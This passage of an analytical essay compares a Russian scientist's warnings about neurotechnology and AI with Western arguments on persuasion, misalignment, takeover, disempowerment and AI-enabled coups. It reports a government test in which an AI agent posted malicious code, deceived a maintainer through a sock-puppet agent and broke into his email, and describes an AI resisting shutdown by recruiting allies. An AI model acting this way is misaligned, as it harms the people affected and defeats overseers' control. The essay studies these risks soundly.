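| Memristor network | Work under way | Individual memristors; the 2026 order lists arrays and a prototype processor as expected results |
| Biomachine | The next step | An announcement |

The published results concern individual components. In October 2026 iXBT.com's *МФТИ приблизил появление нейроморфных процессоров* (2026) reported that the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) had made a memristor that holds data for 12 days, whereas an earlier one lost it within seconds. That is a large improvement, but flash memory keeps data for years. A month later CNews's *Учёные МФТИ создали мемристоры для нейроморфного ИИ* (2026) reported that MIPT and the Kurchatov Institute, with colleagues, had developed polymer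 memristors. In December Sputnik's *Russia to Launch First-Of-Its-Kind Research Complex for Electronics of Future* (2026) announced another facility.

Kovalchuk also told Izvestia that scientists know the structure of the brain and can therefore recreate its synapses in hardware. This overstates what they know. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. A Russian neuromorphic processor would also not be the first, since IBM presented one in 2014 and Intel in 2017, though both used conventional silicon circuits. The biomachine has a foreign forerunner too, in a 2022 experiment by the Australian company Cortical Labs and its partners in which neurons grown on a chip got better at a simple version of the video game Pong.

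### Brain implants and proposals for regulation

In June 2021 the business daily Kommersant reported that the Russian government would spend 54 billion roubles, then about $740 million, on a programme called "Brain, Health, Intellect, Innovation" for 2021–2029. Part of it concerned implanted chips that would let people control devices with brain signals. The Academy of Sciences and Moscow State University had devised the programme, and Putin had reportedly approved it that March.

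The science ministry reportedly said at first that the programme was at an early stage. Later the same day, its press service denied working on brain implants and said the programme had been ruled "unfeasible" in 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It's Researching Brain-Chip AI* (2021). The Kremlin said it knew of no such federal programme. These statements are hard to reconcile and leave it unclear whether any of the money was spent. By 2026 the government was open about the subject, and its order lists designs for implantable brain interfaces among the expected results, although a design is still far from a working implant.

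In *Co-evolution of neurotechnology and AI*, Shenderyuk-Zhidkov, Maksimenko and Hramov (2026) share some of Kovalchuk's fears but give a different answer. One of them is a member of the Federation Council, which Kovalchuk addressed in 2015. They write that neurotechnology, unlike AI, carries a risk of direct interference with the mind. They also describe practical limits that Kovalchuk leaves out. Brain tissue grows over implanted electrodes until they can no longer record, and sensors outside the skull read brain activity much less accurately.

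The three recommend a ban on manipulating minds, compulsory labels on AI-generated content and priority for human oversight. They also want countries to work together, and point to the group of 24 experts that UNESCO appointed in 2024 to draft a global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. Russia can do its own research under international rules, and Kovalchuk himself has called for controls on convergent technologies from the development stage. But international controls would require Russia to let foreigners see what its laboratories are doing, which is hard to reconcile with a programme that treats leadership in these technologies as a matter of national security. A ban on manipulation would also face the same problem as deterrence, because inspectors would need a way to recognise manipulation. Protecting brain data is a simpler place to start. Researchers already collect this data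 and use it in decisions about the people it comes from, and the three authors found no law that specifically covers it.

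## How his warning compares with Western arguments about AI risk

Western researchers share several of Kovalchuk's fears, but they usually begin with AI, which he added to his warning late. They differ from him on how far technology can control people's minds, whether the danger lies in AI's owners or in AI itself, and whether people who lose their jobs could be harmed without anyone planning it. Some of them hold views on national rivalry much like his.

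### Changing opinions and controlling minds

Kovalchuk told the senators in 2015 that brain research offered an easy way to influence people. Researchers have since studied a simpler form of influence by measuring how far a conversation with AI can change a political opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

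On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position they were told to argue. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to offer facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual's opinions or background added less than half a point on average, which counts against the idea that influence depends on finding out what sways each person. But in the most persuasive conditions, almost 30 per cent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

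Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed British policy questions by text without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
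|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had eight hours of coaching and could practise against the AI that had beaten them, but their results did not improve significantly. They matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to roughly the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half.

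In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found that AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour.

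Most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

A lasting shift of two points from one 14-minute conversation could still matter in a close election if a campaign could hold that conversation with millions of people. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas voters at home can end the conversation whenever they like. People can protect themselves to some extent. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a model persuades less when people think it is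 politically biased, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning helps.

These experiments support part of Kovalchuk's case for national technology. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. A country whose citizens get their information from foreign AI has reason to worry about this, whether or not a secret programme exists. But in the 2025 experiments, extra training made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so persuasive AI may spread well beyond a few governments and companies.

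But changing an opinion is far from controlling consciousness, and nothing in the experiments reduced anyone's self-awareness. Someone whose support for a tax rises from 40 to 50 points can still check the claims, talk to friends and change their mind again. The service people in Kovalchuk's warning would have lost much of this ability.

Brain technology comes closer to what he describes because it acts on the brain directly. Shenderyuk-Zhidkov and colleagues, the Russian reviewers who want a ban on manipulating minds, describe several methods. Magnetic pulses from outside the skull can excite or suppress groups of neurons. Implanted electrodes treat Parkinson's disease, and developers are working on implants to prevent epileptic seizures. Some systems read brain activity and stimulate the brain in response. Researchers have also used light to control genetically modified neurons in mice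 and monkeys.

Electrodes implanted for Parkinson's disease can sometimes change a patient's mood or make them more impulsive, so it is reasonable to worry about interference with personality. But doctors cannot use the electrodes to choose what a patient believes, for example about a foreign government. Implants also require surgery on each person, which makes them a poor way to influence a whole population. On present evidence, the methods that can reach millions of people have only modest effects.

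### Dangerous owners and dangerous machines

Kovalchuk worries more about the people who control technology than about AI itself, because he thinks AI can do only what people have taught it. Верпета quotes him as saying in the September 2026 documentary that AI is getting worse. He based this on reports he had come across somewhere about its "IQ", and on the idea that AI reflects the intelligence of its makers. He called AI "unique" for average tasks but joked that it could not yet compete even with him.

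The makers' intelligence does not limit how capable an AI can become. Shenderyuk-Zhidkov and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017 and surpassed every existing Go program. None of its programmers could play at that level.

Mathematics is a harder test of whether AI can invent anything. On 6 October 2026, about two weeks after Kovalchuk's remark appeared, OpenAI released 372 results by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns problems where finding the best answer takes too long, so programmers settle for a good one.

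For example, suppose you want to divide a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are split up. A well-known fast method always splits at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best possible division. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that specialists believe have none.

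Proofs in this area rely on codes, which write information with enough repetition that testing a few symbols can reveal errors. Earlier attempts used two established codes and got stuck. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), where he also notes that a proof-checking program had certified the result. In November she gave a three-hour talk on how the new tree-structured code avoids the limits of the old ones (Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*).

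The AI learned from human mathematics and worked on a problem that people had posed, but the same is true of human mathematicians. If Kovalchuk argued that its proof therefore contained nothing new, the same reasoning would rule out almost every human invention. Moshkovitz did find the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, so the AI was better at finding a proof than at explaining it.

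There is no sign of decline in mathematics either. By late November, AI had contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had shown exactly how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not expected the multiplication problem to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in his field.

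An AI that can find methods its makers did not teach it may also find ways of misbehaving that they did not foresee. The argument about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, starts from this possibility. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made this argument in Toronto in November 2026. He spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth and that a person trying to stop them would have no more success than one trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

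The risk comes partly from how companies train AI. In a method Christiano helped invent, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model can get a high rating by being helpful or by merely looking helpful, and raters find it harder to tell the difference as the model becomes more capable.

Christiano gave an example from a test of Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) posted malicious code on a software-sharing site to complete its assignment. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

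The agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, so this is not evidence that it wanted power for itself. But nobody had asked it to deceive the maintainer, and it used manipulation to pursue that task. This does not settle whether a more capable system would go on to take over, and Christiano's three-year figure is his own judgement. He is also unsure about the timing. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if developers do not slow down.

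Christiano and Kovalchuk both expect the public to be manipulated, but in Christiano's account the manipulator may be the AI itself. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes another of the lectures, in which Christiano described how a system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and set people against one another. The public might not know whether the trouble came from AI or from a government or company abusing it. An AI could easily mislead a state in this way if the state already expected a foreign elite to be behind every manipulation.

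Kovalchuk's remedy, national ownership, may protect Russia from misuse by a foreign owner. It would do little against misalignment, because a Russian system could also learn to deceive the people who rate it. He would find this risk hard to dismiss, because in 2019 he forecast machines "with elements of consciousness", which would presumably do more than repeat what they had learned.

### People the economy no longer needs

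Kovalchuk expects AI to leave many people without work, and he explains falling birth rates as a deliberate Western response. Several Western writers also think people could lose their economic value, but they describe how the harm could happen without anyone planning it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the most general version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin with why large institutions serve people at all. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People can therefore influence these institutions by striking, refusing orders or taking their money elsewhere, even where their formal rights are weak.

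AI could remove these sources of influence one at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut competitors that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on workers' taxes, and automated police and armies reduce its need for people's cooperation. People may also come to rely on AI for news, art and companionship. These changes reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need many workers can still lobby governments and shape culture. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but people could end up unable to reverse the result.

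*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this with the "resource curse". A ruler whose income comes from oil can neglect schools and public opinion, because the money arrives whether or not the population is educated and content. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give governments and companies a similar income. They expect companies to replace junior workers first, then increasingly senior ones.

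Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. Strong institutions may therefore prevent the curse, though Norway's case suggests they need to be in place before the money arrives. Norway's government also still needed Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

Neither account depends on the hidden policy Kovalchuk alleges or on an elite that wants fewer people, and both fit better with the evidence that governments generally want more births. An indifferent elite would be enough, and people could lose influence even under leaders who wished them well. These arguments are harder to test than his, though, because AI has not yet taken over most work in any country. Voters may also use the influence they still have to secure a share of the gains.

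In June 2026 Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These measures could replace lost income, but they would not by themselves replace lost influence, because people who live on state payments cannot go on strike if the state ignores them.

The closest Western parallel to Kovalchuk's fear of an elite is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups normally need the cooperation of many people, who may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for instance, members of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI could remove the need for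 their cooperation.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly order AI systems to be loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer could secretly build such loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack opponents and design weapons.

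In this account, the obedient servant is software rather than a specially bred "service person". That makes the account more plausible, because developers already train AI to follow instructions. It also better explains what the elite would gain.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. Kovalchuk wants the state to own the technology. That would keep it from a foreign elite, but Davidson and colleagues worry, among others, about a head of state who controls a country's most capable AI.

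### Rivalry and national leads

Kovalchuk's case for a national programme, with its comparison to the atomic bomb, rests on the belief that others will continue if Russia stops. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasons similarly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had called it reckless to build AI too fast.

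Many Western officials also base their arguments about AI on rivalry, usually with China. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. The argument that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states is unlikely to reassure people in Moscow, and each side can cite the other's programme to justify its own.

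The difference is that Amodei also proposes limits on his own side. He wants American law to require five things:

- risk assessments by AI companies
- testing and auditing of their systems
- independent evaluators who work inside the companies with access like that of employees
- a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without pause
- control over the general pace of development.

He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Kovalchuk has called for control from the development stage, but the 2026 Russian order assigns his own institute to assess research that it partly carries out.

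Amodei's limits are so far mostly proposals. He suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next one. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though it is also delaying part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Dario Amodei's critics doubt that he should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing too, and considers even its best safety practices inadequate.

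A lead in AI can make the world safer if the leader uses it to slow down. A country that is six months ahead and pauses for 90 days while its rival carries on will still be about three months ahead, but a second pause would use up the lead. This is why Amodei wants both export controls and an understanding with China. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

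The lead also has to be secure. According to Patel, Christiano argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If China stole the most advanced AI during a burst of rapid progress, an American company that noticed something wrong with its own models would have lost the chance to slow down.

Russia is not ahead in AI, so Kovalchuk's programme, if it succeeded, would at first just add another competitor. That could make Russians safer from foreign misuse of AI and give Moscow more influence in negotiations. One more government would also have to agree before anyone could safely slow AI development.
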